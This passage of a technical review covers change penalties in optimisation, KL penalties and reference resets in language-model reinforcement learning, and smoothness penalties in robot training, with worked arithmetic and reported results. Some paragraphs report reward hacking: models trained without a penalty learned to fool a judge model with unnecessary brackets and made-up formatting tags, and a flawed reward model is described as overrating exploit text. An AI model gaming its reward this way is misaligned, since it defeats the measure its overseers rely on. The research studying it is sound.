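These experiments are weaker evidence about change penalties than about changing loads. Mulvaney-Kemp and colleagues use a hard limit on how far each generator can move in one step, which acts like a penalty that is zero up to the limit and infinite beyond it. They compare different loads under the same limit, but not different limits under the same load, so the results do not establish that the limit helped. Ding and colleagues report that the 16 paths also converge under the continuous rule, which has a quadratic penalty, but they give no unpenalised run for comparison.

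Mulvaney-Kemp and colleagues also offer an explanation that does not depend on lag. The load may pass through a level at which the problem is easy. An agent in a poor well escapes if that well is missing at that level, as happens with the left well in the two-well loss when the tilt passes 1.54. This explanation fits the three experiments with regular waves, where the number of distinct paths falls until it equals the smallest number of local solutions found at any point in the cycle.

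Their theory treats changes in the load as noise that smooths narrow wells out of the loss. They prove a bound on the agent's final distance from the global minimum that grows without limit as the penalty becomes very weak or very strong. The proof assumes that the smoothed loss leads towards the global minimum from every point, which they concede is hard to verify for a real grid.

### When the motion does not help

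A change penalty can help an agent leave a poor optimum only if the objective keeps moving. Ding and colleagues note that an agent tracks a stationary minimum perfectly at any inertia, so adjusting the inertia parameter a will not free it. The traps described earlier for a stationary objective therefore remain.

If the wells drift steadily to the right at speed v, the push is a constant av to the left, so it can never help an agent cross to a better well on its right. If the wells move back and forth, the push alternates between left and right, so it can also push an agent out of a good well, as in the run with a = 0.8.

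The push also does not necessarily favour the better well, because an agent's ability to leave a well depends on how steep its sides are, not how deep it is. Suppose a poor well's sides have a slope of 2 and a height of 1, while a better well's sides have a slope of 0.5 and a height of 1.5. With ab = 1, the push can carry an agent out of the better well but not out of the poor one. Ding and colleagues do not establish for which problems every poor well is easier to leave than the best one.

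A designer can reduce the risk by lowering the inertia over time. Ding and colleagues suggest starting with a large value to escape shallow wells, then switching to a small one to follow the global minimum closely. This schedule is the reverse of gradually raising a penalty, and it works only if the agent is in the right well when the inertia falls.

If the objective is stationary, a designer can move it deliberately. Fattahi and colleagues prove that a back-and-forth motion that gradually dies away can free an agent from every poor minimum, if the motion is strong enough at first and fades before it can bring the agent back. The loss then stops moving, so no permanent lag remains. Mulvaney-Kemp and colleagues similarly vary the load at random for 100 steps. Depending on the sequence, some or all of their starting points led to the best solution. *An Iterative Approach to Finding Global Solutions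 of AC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) instead uses information from each local solution to guide a deterministic search for a better one.

### Escape by noise

Random exploration can free an agent even if the objective stands still. Suppose the agent follows the continuous rule but its estimate of the slope contains random errors with variance σ² per unit of time. When the noise is weak, a standard result in physics due to Hendrik Kramers gives the average time to cross a barrier of height B:

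(2πa/√(k₁k₂)) × exp(2aB/σ²)

where k₁ and k₂ are the curvatures at the bottom of the well and the top of the barrier, both taken as positive. The time grows exponentially with the height of the barrier.

When the poor well in the sliding example is held still, B is 0.42. With a = 0.1 and σ² = 0.02, the agent takes about 17 time units on average to escape. Doubling the height of the whole loss raises the average to about 530. If the agent escaped by motion instead, the same doubling would only double the required push, from 0.63 to 1.26.

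The inertia from a change penalty can help an agent escape when the objective moves, but make escape by chance much slower. Raising a from 0.1 to 0.3 freed the agent when the wells were sliding with b = 5. With the wells still and the same noise, the same increase lengthens the average escape time from 17 units to about 200,000, because the agent averages out more of the random errors.

Noise distinguishes better between deep and shallow wells. The barrier out of the better well is 2.67 high, and at a = 0.1 the agent would take about 70 billion time units to cross it. Noise also works without motion in a helpful direction. But it gives only a probability of escape by a given time, whereas Fattahi and colleagues' conditions guarantee escape.

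## Penalties on changes in a policy's probabilities

Noise and sliding wells can help an agent over a barrier. An agent that chooses probabilities instead of a single action may have no barrier to cross. Language models in reinforcement learning are agents of this kind, and their usual change penalty is the KL divergence from a reference policy. (The worked examples in this section are original arithmetic unless they name a source.)

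### Going around the barrier

If the agent faces the two-well loss at h = 0.5 and acts only at the bottom of a well, it chooses just the probability p of the right-hand well. That well is better by about 1, so every percentage point of probability shifted to it, from the first to the last, lowers the expected loss by about 0.01. The barrier's height has no effect because the agent never acts at x = 0, where the barrier peaks.

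Language-model training usually maximises a reward instead of minimising a loss. The expected reward is Σ π(y) r(y), where π(y) is the probability of response y and r(y) is its reward. This sum is linear in the probabilities, and the KL penalty is convex in them. Expected reward minus penalty therefore has a single peak, which an agent that can set every probability freely will reach by going uphill.

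A small first step towards a better response always produces a net gain, as it does under a quadratic penalty on a slope. The only exception is a response with a reference probability of zero, because any shift towards it carries an infinite penalty.

### A fixed anchor holds the agent back without memory

Suppose the agent chooses between behaviours A and B. The reference policy gives B the probability q, the new policy gives it p, and B's reward is higher by Δ. Apart from a constant, the agent maximises

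pΔ − β[ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ]

Setting the slope with respect to p to zero gives

log[ p/(1 − p) ] = log[ q/(1 − q) ] + Δ/β

The best policy's odds on B are therefore the reference odds multiplied by exp(Δ/β). For any number of responses, the same calculation gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

so the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp(reward/β).

If B has a reference probability of one in a million and an advantage of 1, it becomes the more likely behaviour only when exp(1/β) exceeds a million, which requires β below 1/13.8, or about 0.072.

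| β | Factor on the odds of B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.07 | 1.6 million | 62% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

The change from A to B is steep but continuous. At β = 0.1, B is as likely as A when its advantage is 1.38, and its probability rises from 10% to 90% as the advantage goes from 1.16 to 1.60. If the advantage then falls, the probability goes back down the same curve, without hysteresis, because the formula contains only the current rewards and the fixed reference. But if B's advantage stays at 1, the agent keeps choosing A about 98% of the time, no matter how long it trains.

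Designers often want this effect. For example, if B is a kind of text that a flawed reward model overrates by 1, any β above 0.072 keeps this exploit in the minority. But the penalty equally suppresses a good answer that is just as rare and has the same reward.

### A moving anchor accumulates the past

If the anchor is the agent's own previous policy, each update multiplies the current odds by exp(Δ/β), so the log-odds after many updates equal the starting log-odds plus the sum of all past advantages divided by β.

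Suppose β = 1 and A is better by 0.1 for 1,000 updates, starting from even odds. The odds against B are then e¹⁰⁰ to one, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³ to one. If B then becomes better by 0.1, the agent needs another 1,000 updates to return to even odds. After 900 of them, B's probability is still about 0.005%.

Weakening the penalty does not shorten this delay. A smaller β speeds up the return to B, but it also drives the odds further towards A beforehand, and the two effects cancel. The delay that Mhaisen and Iosifidis found in the standard algorithm for fixed charges has the same cause. The ski-rental rule works better because its running total starts only when the other option becomes better.

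This dependence on the past meets the definition of hysteresis. Suppose B's advantage rises steadily from −0.1 to 0.1, and the agent starts at even odds. B becomes the better behaviour halfway through, but the sum of advantages returns to zero only at the end, whether the sweep takes 100 updates or 100,000. The agent is not trapped, though, because B will become the more likely behaviour if it keeps any advantage for long enough.

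### Keeping a share for every option

A simple remedy is to stop any probability from becoming too small. If the agent gives each of the two behaviours a probability of at least 1%, the odds against B never exceed 99 to one. Since log 99 is 4.6, the agent in the example returns to even odds after about 46 updates instead of 1,000. With this floor, a weaker penalty does help, and at β = 0.1 the return takes five updates.

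The idea comes from *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998), which studies how to combine the predictions of several experts when the best expert changes over time. For losses of at most 1 per round, the paper compares its method with the best way of dividing the sequence into segments and following one expert in each. The method's extra loss depends on the number of experts, the number of changes and the loss of the best division, but not on the length of the sequence.

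Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, write the method, known as fixed share, as

pⱼ = α/d + (1 − α)vⱼ

where vⱼ is the probability of option j after the usual multiplicative update, d is the number of options and α is the share that the agent spreads evenly (here α is a proportion, not the strength of a linear penalty). They also analyse a version that moves the probabilities to the nearest point at which each is at least α/d, and they prove essentially the same guarantee for both. In 10,000 rounds with two options and losses between 0 and 1, fixed share loses at most about 320 more than the best sequence with one change, if the designer tunes it for that many changes.

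The versions can still behave differently. With two options and α = 0.02, both guarantee B a probability of at least 1%, but under fixed share B's probability settles at 9.5% while A is better by 0.1, because the even share restores B's probability faster than such a small advantage removes it. B then passes even odds after 18 updates, compared with 46 under the strict floor. However, fixed share loses an average of about 0.01 per update while A is better, compared with 0.001 under the strict floor.

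A language model has too many possible responses to keep a 1% probability on each. A designer can instead mix in a whole policy, such as an earlier version of the model.

### What the exact theory omits

The formulas assume that the agent knows the reward of every response and can set each probability independently. A training algorithm instead samples a few responses to each prompt, scores them and adjusts the network's weights in small steps.

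Sampling matters most for rare behaviours. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, compares the reward for each response with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. If every response in the group fails, the rewards are equal and the model has no difference to learn from. In *Scaling Up RL*, a report from NVIDIA, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) therefore discard prompts on which the model always succeeds or always fails. They mostly sample 16 responses per prompt. A solution with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups of that size, and one with a probability of one in a million appears in about one group in 62,500.

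Small steps are slow even without sampling error. Suppose a single weight sets the log-odds of B. The slope of the expected reward with respect to that weight is p(1 − p)Δ, which is about a millionth of Δ when p is one in a million. The agent is on a plateau and has no barrier to cross, but with Δ = 1 and a step size of 1, it needs about a million steps to reach even odds by following this slope. The exact update with a moving anchor and β = 1 needs 14 steps.

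Barriers can also return if the policy cannot take every shape. Suppose the agent draws its action in the two-well loss from a bell curve with mean m and a fixed standard deviation σ, and can adjust only m. Its expected loss is

m⁴ − (2 − 6σ²)m² − hm + constant

At h = 0, this has two wells whenever σ is below 0.58. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with standard deviation σ and means m and m′ is (m − m′)²/(2σ²), so the KL penalty is a quadratic penalty with μ = β/σ². With σ = 0.1, β = 0.01 and a moving anchor, μ is 1, and a myopic agent with global search stays on the left until h reaches 0.85, compared with 0.87 for single actions.

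A neural network is much more flexible than a bell curve of fixed width, so the example does not show that language-model training has such wells. But the expected reward is linear in the probabilities and not in the weights that produce them, so the proof that there is no barrier does not carry over to the weights.

### Resetting the reference

Designers who find a fixed reference too restrictive can replace it with the current policy from time to time. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the first round multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), the next multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again, and so on. After k rounds,

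π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(k r(y)/β)

which is the optimum for the original reference with a penalty of β/k. Ackermann and colleagues derive this equivalence. With β = 0.3, a one-in-a-million behaviour with an advantage of 1 has a probability of 0.003% after one round, 38% after four and 95% after five. If the behaviour is an exploit, the protection wears off at the same rate. Resets also bring back the memory of a moving anchor, because each new reference carries the results of earlier rounds.

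In theory, resets achieve nothing that a weaker penalty would not. Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training language models to summarise Reddit posts. One reward model, the "gold" model, stood in for people's true preferences. A second reward model learned from the gold model's labels on pairs of summaries and supplied the reward during training. The researchers compared a run at β = 0.06 without resets to a run at β = 0.3 that reset the reference every 200 steps. At step 1,200, where they expected the two to match, the training rewards were similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets.

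They also measured how often the gold model preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary.

| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

A further test kept the original reference but lowered the penalty to β/k in round k, so that each round had the same theoretical optimum as with resets. This did better than a constant penalty but worse than resets. The gap between this method and resets must therefore come from the path that training takes.

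Ackermann and colleagues attribute it to flatness. Late in each round, after the training reward has levelled off, the policy settles where small changes in its weights hardly affect the reward. Their measurements indicate that the reward model is also more accurate there, and the next round starts from there. Longer rounds gave better results, as this explanation predicts. But their proof assumes continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution, while language models choose among discrete words.

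The benefit did not carry over to AlpacaFarm, a broader set of instructions, with another language model as the judge. Resetting the reference won slightly more comparisons than keeping it fixed for the smallest model (17.4% against 16.9%), but fewer for the two larger ones (27.1% against 27.6%, and 49.2% against 52.8%).

Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer, resetting the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following for about 16,000 GPU hours, over eight successive runs. The final model improved on its starting point by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

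They explain the resets by saying that the KL term gradually comes to dominate the loss and shrinks the updates. When they extended the first run without a reset, its score on programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset with otherwise unchanged settings, the scores kept improving. But each reset also cleared the optimiser's internal state, and later ones coincided with new data, changes to the reward or more samples per prompt, so the results do not isolate the effect of moving the anchor.

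The penalty was also very weak, at β = 0.0001. In the exact theory, a one-in-a-million behaviour would need an advantage of only 0.0014 to reach even odds. This comparison is rough because GRPO rescales the rewards, but it suggests that such a penalty affects training mainly by changing the path it takes and has little effect on the optimum.

Training can also reset the reference policy when the current policy has moved a set distance from it, instead of on a schedule. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* describes training a model to reason in languages other than English. The initial KL constraint slowed the change of language, so the training procedure replaces the reference with the current policy whenever the KL loss exceeds 0.2.

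### When the penalty is too weak or too strong

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, until its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, was about to decline. To test a range of penalties, they continued training from this best checkpoint with different values of β, using the checkpoint itself as the reference.

Without a penalty, the validation score fell immediately, although the training reward kept rising. Penalties with β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall. At β = 1, the score was stable but stopped improving. With the original base model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated rapidly. A fixed reference can therefore do harm if it pulls the agent towards a policy that the agent has already surpassed.

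Huang and colleagues attribute the failure of the weaker penalties to the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty discourages the policy from producing responses that are unlikely under the reference, but does little to discourage it from dropping likely ones. Suppose the reference uses ten solution methods equally often, and the policy comes to use one almost always and each of the others once in a million times. The usual divergence is then 2.3, while the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the policy, is 10.1. In their experiments, raising β reduced the usual divergence much more than the opposite one.

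The direction of the penalty cannot fully explain the narrowing, which must come at least partly from sampling and from the search over weights. At the exact optimum, two responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy. So if all correct answers earn the same reward, the optimum does not make a common correct method more likely relative to a rare one.

Huang and colleagues' remedy, ARMOR, resembles fixed share. It adds one correct response from the reference policy to every group of samples, and it trains a mixture of the current policy and the reference instead of the current policy alone. It has no KL penalty. Compared with the best checkpoint of ordinary training, ARMOR raised the average score on three sets of competition problems from 40.6% to 45.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.6% to 54.3% for an 8-billion-parameter one. They chose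 checkpoints by their score on the 2024 AIME, one of the three sets, which probably inflates the gain on that set, but the scores on the other two also rose.

Both parts of the method were necessary. Training eventually collapsed without the added reference responses. With them but without the mixture, training was stable but reached a lower peak. Resetting the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps gave better results than never resetting it.

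ARMOR's final performance still depended on the checkpoint it started from. When it started from a later checkpoint whose performance had already declined, the model recovered but ended up performing worse than the one that started from the best checkpoint. The starting weights and the reference both differed between these runs, so either could have caused the difference in performance.

### Whether training goes beyond the starting model

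Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a language model better at producing answers it could already produce. In the exact theory, training cannot produce a response to which the reference gives zero probability. But a language model normally gives every text some probability, however small, so the disagreement is about how rare a behaviour can be and still become common. If rewards differ by at most 1, a fixed penalty of β = 0.1 allows the odds of one response relative to another to grow by a factor of at most about 22,000. At β = 0.001, that maximum has more than 400 digits, and training is limited by whether the response ever appears in a sample.

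Liu and colleagues' results partly support the sceptics. Their model often made no meaningful progress on the harder categories of logic puzzle. They attribute this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge, and suggest that the model may need more fine-tuning data first. Some of the large average gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model had put its answers in a box instead of between the required tags.

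However, training can make a rare solution common before ever sampling it whole. Suppose a solution needs four steps, and the starting model gets each one right 3% of the time. The full solution then has a probability of less than one in a million. If training on easier problems raises each step to 50%, the full solution's probability rises to about 6%, and the algorithm can start to reinforce it directly. This depends on the network using the same weights for different problems, which the theory of independent probabilities leaves out.

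*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* takes a similar approach to training models to reason in other languages. It first fine-tunes a model on solutions in which 30% of the steps are translated from English. It then rewards correct answers with at least 10% of their steps in the target language, and gradually raises this requirement to 95%. On one set of mathematics problems, a comparable existing model almost never gave a correct answer with its reasoning in the target language. The trained model did so 32% of the time, compared with 20% for a method that rewards the language of the whole response from the start. The model had already learned some of the new behaviour from the translated examples before reinforcement learning began, so the result is evidence for using intermediate steps, but not for reinforcement learning alone.

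Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is a common measure of what a model is capable of. If reinforcement learning only concentrated probability on answers the model could already find, pass@k should not rise when k is large. Huang and colleagues tested their method in three settings. Average pass@16 rose from 60.5% to 62.3% in the first and from 70.6% to 72.2% in the second, and stayed at 56.8% in the third. They conclude that the method raises the model's problem-solving ceiling.

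These gains are too small and too indirect to settle the question. The "before" scores come from models that had already gone through reinforcement learning, not from the original model. Sixteen attempts are also few. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 5% to 50%, pass@16 rises from 56% to almost 100%, even though the original model would also have solved the problem given a hundred attempts.

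### Whether to drop the penalty

According to Ackermann and colleagues, some developers have dropped the KL penalty, including those of the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, while those of Kimi K2 kept it. If a fixed rule checks the answers, there is no reward model to exploit, and the penalty may only keep the model near a poor starting point.

Liu and colleagues reply that this argument often applies to base models without supervised fine-tuning. Their starting model could already reason coherently, and they found that a small penalty kept its responses more varied and its training more stable. Variety matters because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of identical responses.

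Ackermann and colleagues compared both choices on grade-school mathematics problems. A rule checked the answers in one condition, and a small language model judged them in the other. The table gives the true accuracy of the trained models, including those trained with gradient regularisation, the alternative they propose.

| Reward | Model size (parameters) | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
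|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy and made almost no difference to the larger one's. With the judge, it prevented a large drop in the larger model's accuracy, which fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% without a penalty. Unpenalised models learned to fool the judge, for example by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up formatting tags. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, because Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the penalty strength for this experiment. They did tune it on AlpacaFarm, where all three model sizes won more comparisons with the penalty than without it.

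Training without a penalty can go wrong even with a rule-based reward. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the reward was accurate, but validation scores fell because the model learned patterns that worked on the training problems and failed on new ones. The weaker KL penalties did not prevent this, so the result supports some form of stabilisation, but not necessarily a KL penalty.

Gradient regularisation penalises the steepness of the expected reward with respect to the model's weights. It uses no reference policy, so it does not penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, however far it goes. It did better than the KL penalty in every row of the table and at all three model sizes on AlpacaFarm. But Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favour a region where the reward is flat and wrong, and even cause the exploitation it is meant to prevent. They did not observe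 this in their experiments.

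## Smoothness penalties in robot training

A KL penalty limits how far training can move an agent's policy. In robot training, designers also add a linear or quadratic penalty on the change from one motor command to the next, because most task rewards do not discourage jitter.

Some designers subtract the penalty from the reward, and others add it to the loss used to update the controller's network. Either way, the penalty acts only during training. The finished controller's response to an observation does not depend on its earlier actions, unless the observation includes its last command. The main risk is therefore that training settles on a poor controller.

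### Standing still as a local optimum

A robot that stands still incurs no change penalty. If the penalty is strong enough, standing still becomes the best behaviour, and the designer has set the wrong objective. A weaker penalty can leave the task worth doing but make standing still a local optimum, because early in training the robot's clumsy movements incur the penalty before they earn any reward.

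A small example shows both problems. (It is original arithmetic, as are the other calculations in this section that name no source.) Let m, between 0 and 1, be the size of the robot's movements, and suppose that successive commands differ by m. The task reward per step is m⁴, so small twitches earn almost nothing, and the penalty is quadratic. The robot's total per step is

m⁴ − (μ/2)m²

With μ = 1, the total is 0.5 for full motion and 0 for standing still, but it is negative for every m between 0 and 0.71 and lowest at m = 0.5. A training algorithm that makes only small improvements will therefore stay at m = 0 unless random exploration produces movements larger than 0.5. With μ = 0.04, movements larger than 0.1 are enough.

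| Penalty strength | Best behaviour | Training that starts at rest | Training that starts at full motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ between 0 and 2 | full motion | stays at rest | keeps moving |
| μ between 2 and 4 | standing still | stays at rest | keeps moving |
| μ above 4 | standing still | stays at rest | slows to a stop |

A designer can tell the two problems apart by starting training from a competent controller with the full penalty applied. If the controller keeps doing the task and scores higher than it would by standing still, the objective is sound and the problem was the order of training. Both conditions matter, because with μ between 2 and 4 the controller keeps doing the task even though standing still would score higher. If the controller stops doing the task, the penalty is probably too strong, although unstable training can have the same effect.

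### Learning the task before adding penalties

A reward curriculum first trains the agent on the task reward alone, then adds the penalties. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) tests this on 15 simulated control tasks with two standard training algorithms, TD3 and SAC, and four random seeds. It penalises the size of commands rather than the change between them, but a robot that sends only zero commands avoids both penalties.

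The table gives their TD3 results on two tasks: keeping an object spinning with a finger and making a two-legged walker run. All scores include the full penalty, even for agents that trained without it.

| Training | Finger spin | Walker run |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 191 ± 34 | −301 ± 72 |
| Full reward from the start | −80 ± 1 | −61 ± 5 |
| Task reward, then full reward | 561 ± 74 | 202 ± 126 |

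On finger spin, the baseline agents, which trained with the penalty from the start, scored −80. An agent would get the same score by commanding zero throughout, because TD3 adds exploration noise with an average size of 0.08, which adds up to a penalty of 80 over an episode of 1,000 steps. Agents that had never trained with the penalty earned more under the penalised reward, so standing still was not the best behaviour and the baseline agents were stuck. On walker run, training on the task reward alone produced a controller that scored worse than the baseline, and only the curriculum led to running that earned enough task reward to outweigh its penalty.

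Freitag and colleagues also tested the effects of the trained network and the stored experience separately. Replacing the network with an untrained one at the switch to the full reward reduced performance substantially, while deleting the stored experience had little effect. The final objective was the same in every run, so the difference in performance came from the starting policy.

Their results also show why a failed survival test is hard to interpret. On a task where a cart must swing a pole upright, SAC with the curriculum scored 725 after training with half the penalty and −79 after training with all of it. Both scores include the full penalty, so the agents trained with the full penalty ended with a far worse controller than was possible. They either had not learned the task by the end of the first phase or lost the skill afterwards. Freitag and colleagues report that some successful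 policies deteriorated in the second phase.

*Decoupling Task and Behavior* extends the method to robot arms, with penalties on the difference between successive commands, on changes in joint velocity and on the size of commands. The reward is

(1 − w) × task reward + w × penalty terms

After the task reward levels off, w rises from zero to its target over 200,000 steps. With a target of 0.25, the average success rate on four manipulation tasks was 97.6%, compared with 62.1% for agents trained on the full reward from the start. On the task of pulling a cube with a tool, the curriculum raised SAC's average full reward from 0.00 to 0.29, so the baseline had settled on a behaviour that scored lower on the reward it was trained to maximise. These results come from three seeds per setting.

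With a target of 0.75, success was close to zero in either order. At this weight, the penalties count three times as much as the task reward, compared with a third as much at w = 0.25. The first phase does not depend on the target, so the curriculum agents had probably learned the task and then lost it, as the small example predicts for μ above 4. But unstable training remains a possible cause until the full rewards of a competent controller and a motionless one are compared at this weight.

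A mobile robot in the same study is a clearer case of a changed objective. The robot earned 10 for reaching its goal, plus smaller amounts at every step for driving smoothly, keeping to a reference speed and following a planned path. Setting w = 0.5 also halved the goal reward, which made earning only the smaller amounts the better policy. Steady driving at the reference speed earned 0.5 per step for speed and smoothness, so ten more steps earned 5, as much as reaching the goal. The researchers therefore kept the goal reward at its full value in their main experiments.

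The study also repeated the test with two seeds, replacing the trained network with an untrained one at the switch. This time, the new network was unstable for a while but reached a similar final performance. A likely reason is that the penalties rose gradually, so the new network could learn the task while they were still weak. In the 2024 experiment, the full penalty applied immediately. For an agent that kept its trained network, switching immediately to the full penalty worked almost as well as raising it gradually.

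### Raising the penalty throughout training

Ahn and colleagues' method, CATS (Conditioning for Action using only Temporal Smoothness), has no separate first phase. It adds a quadratic penalty on the difference between the commands for successive states. The penalty's strength rises linearly from zero at the start of training to its full value at the end. They compared this with penalties held at half or full strength throughout, on simulated robots with four legs (Ant), one leg (Hopper) and two legs (Walker). PPO is another standard training algorithm. The table gives the average return (total task reward per episode) over ten training runs.

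| Algorithm and robot | No penalty | Half strength | Full strength | Linear rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Ant | 1,411 | 3,024 | 2,973 | 2,973 |
| PPO, Hopper | 2,658 | 2,784 | 2,664 | 3,002 |
| PPO, Walker | 3,510 | 3,777 | 3,188 | 4,071 |
| SAC, Ant | 3,656 | 3,129 | 2,572 | 4,251 |
| SAC, Hopper | 2,656 | 2,807 | 2,893 | 3,046 |
| SAC, Walker | 4,189 | 4,465 | 4,362 | 4,714 |

The linear rise gave the highest return in five of the six settings, but SAC on Ant was the only one where its 95% confidence interval did not overlap that of either constant penalty. There, the full penalty cut the return by 30%, while the linear rise increased it by 16%. For PPO on Ant, the penalty doubled the return whether or not it rose gradually, so smoothing helped the agent learn.

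The SAC result on Ant does not show that the better controller would keep its performance under the full penalty, because the penalty reaches full strength only as training ends. The controller was also much less smooth than the one trained with the full penalty throughout (0.56 against 0.29, where lower is smoother). It may have reached a better optimum, or it may have had too little time under a strong penalty for its performance to degrade. Holding the penalty at full strength for longer would distinguish the two.

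Kwak and Hwang come closer to testing whether trained controllers remain competent when a smoothness penalty is added. They continued training SAC controllers that were already competent, now with a penalty for departing from the command that a second network predicted from the preceding state. The return rose from 3,330 to 3,478 on Hopper and fell from 4,467 to 4,419 on Walker, both changes well within the spread of the results, and the commands became about 15% smoother. The controllers therefore remained competent, but the small gain in smoothness suggests that the penalty was mild.

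### Over-smoothing

A controller can also learn the task but respond too weakly, which researchers call over-smoothing or a loss of expressiveness. An early example involves CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), which Mysore and colleagues introduced in 2021. CAPS penalises the distance between successive commands, and the distance between the commands for a state and for a randomly perturbed copy of that state.

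*Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested the part of CAPS that penalizes changes between successive commands. When the agent had to follow a target that jumped back and forth in a square wave, adding the penalty lowered its score from −14.3 to −18.6 and reduced the average change between commands only from 0.15 to 0.14. On a smoothly moving target, the penalty cut the average change from 0.29 to 0.09 but lowered the score from −16.6 to −20.7.

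The alternative, Grad-CAPS, penalises changes in the command's rate of change. If a command moves by 15 and then by 10, CAPS gives the same penalty whether the second move continues in the same direction or reverses, but Grad-CAPS penalises the reversal much more. It also scales the penalty by how far the command travels overall. Under the final formula, an isolated jump of length 1 incurs a penalty of about 1.5 and one of length 2 about 1.8, whereas the CAPS penalty doubles. For large jumps, the Grad-CAPS penalty is therefore closer to a fixed amount. Grad-CAPS scored −14.3 on the square wave, the same as no penalty, and −14.2 on the smooth target, better than no penalty.

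Penalising higher-order changes does not always avoid the problem. In *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2025) compared penalties on the first, second and third differences between commands, with five seeds. The third-order penalty gave the smoothest control on all four of their benchmarks. However, it cut the reward from 1,052 to 725 on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, and from 1,977 to 1,379 on Hopper, where results varied widely between seeds. On a lunar landing task, the reward rose from 204 to 230.

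Ahmed and colleagues used the same coefficient for all three penalties, but the penalties still differ in strength. For a command that alternates between two values, the squared third difference is 16 times the squared first difference. For a single jump, the third-order total is six times the first-order total. The losses on HalfCheetah and Hopper may therefore come from the penalty's strength rather than its order. By contrast, a command that changes at a steady rate incurs no second- or third-order penalty.

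Several of the 2026 redesigns try to smooth only where it does little harm. Kwak and Hwang note that applying the same limit everywhere on how sharply the command responds to the state can prevent the controller from reaching the optimum. Ahn and colleagues' results fit this. In their tests, LipsNet++, a network design that limits sensitivity in every direction, lowered PPO's return on Walker from 3,510 to 2,344. At equal smoothness on Hopper and Walker, penalising only the differences between successive states preserved much more of the return when smoothing was strong.

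*Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) revises L2C2, a method that penalises differences between a controller's responses to nearby states. The size of the neighbourhood depends on how far the robot's state moves in one step. The original version had little effect, partly because its measure of difference levelled off when two responses were far apart. The new version smooths more strongly and prioritises the least smooth cases. On the Ant task, with 20 seeds, stronger smoothing lowered the return, although every agent learned to walk. Kobayashi and Yamanaka attribute the lower return to the task, which rewards speed. The result therefore looks like a conflict between objectives, with no sign that training got stuck.

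### Where smoother controllers do better

Smoothness is sometimes worth more than the benchmark rewards suggest. In heating and cooling, for example, frequent starts waste energy and wear out equipment, so a smoothness penalty can stand in for that energy waste and wear. Ahmed and colleagues also applied their third-order penalty to a simulated two-zone heating and cooling system, with dynamics fitted to data from a building. They report that it cut equipment switching by 60% while keeping the reward competitive, but they do not give the number of switches or runs behind that figure. A controller that responded too late would also switch less often, so the reduction alone does not show that control improved.

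The quadruped experiment is more surprising, because theory suggests that a change penalty should slow an agent's response to a sudden change. Kobayashi and Yamanaka trained controllers in simulation and ran them on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. In ten trials with a fixed sequence of speed commands, the controller with the new L2C2 moved more smoothly and used less energy than the one without it, and their tracking errors did not differ significantly. Partway through training, the controller with the new L2C2 had the larger error, so smoothing may have delayed learning without making the final controller less accurate.

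They then removed the pauses between commands and doubled the sideways speed. The robot without L2C2 fell, while the one with it followed the commands. The evidence is a video, with no count of trials. Both controllers had trained with the standard reward terms for smooth motion, so the one that fell had also been trained with change penalties. L2C2 makes the controller less sensitive to small differences in what it observes, rather than tying each command directly to the previous one. This can prevent an overreaction that tips the robot over.

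The ranking of controllers in simulation can reverse on real hardware. Ahn and colleagues trained controllers to move a robot arm to a target and hold it there. In simulation, the controller without a penalty always came within 10 cm, but on the real arm it oscillated and succeeded on 8% of 36 targets. CATS succeeded on 72% and CAPS on 50%. On a task that required placing a cube, the unpenalised controller succeeded in four of ten trials, CATS in five and CAPS in six, but these differences are too small to rank them.

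### Whether these tasks contain a barrier

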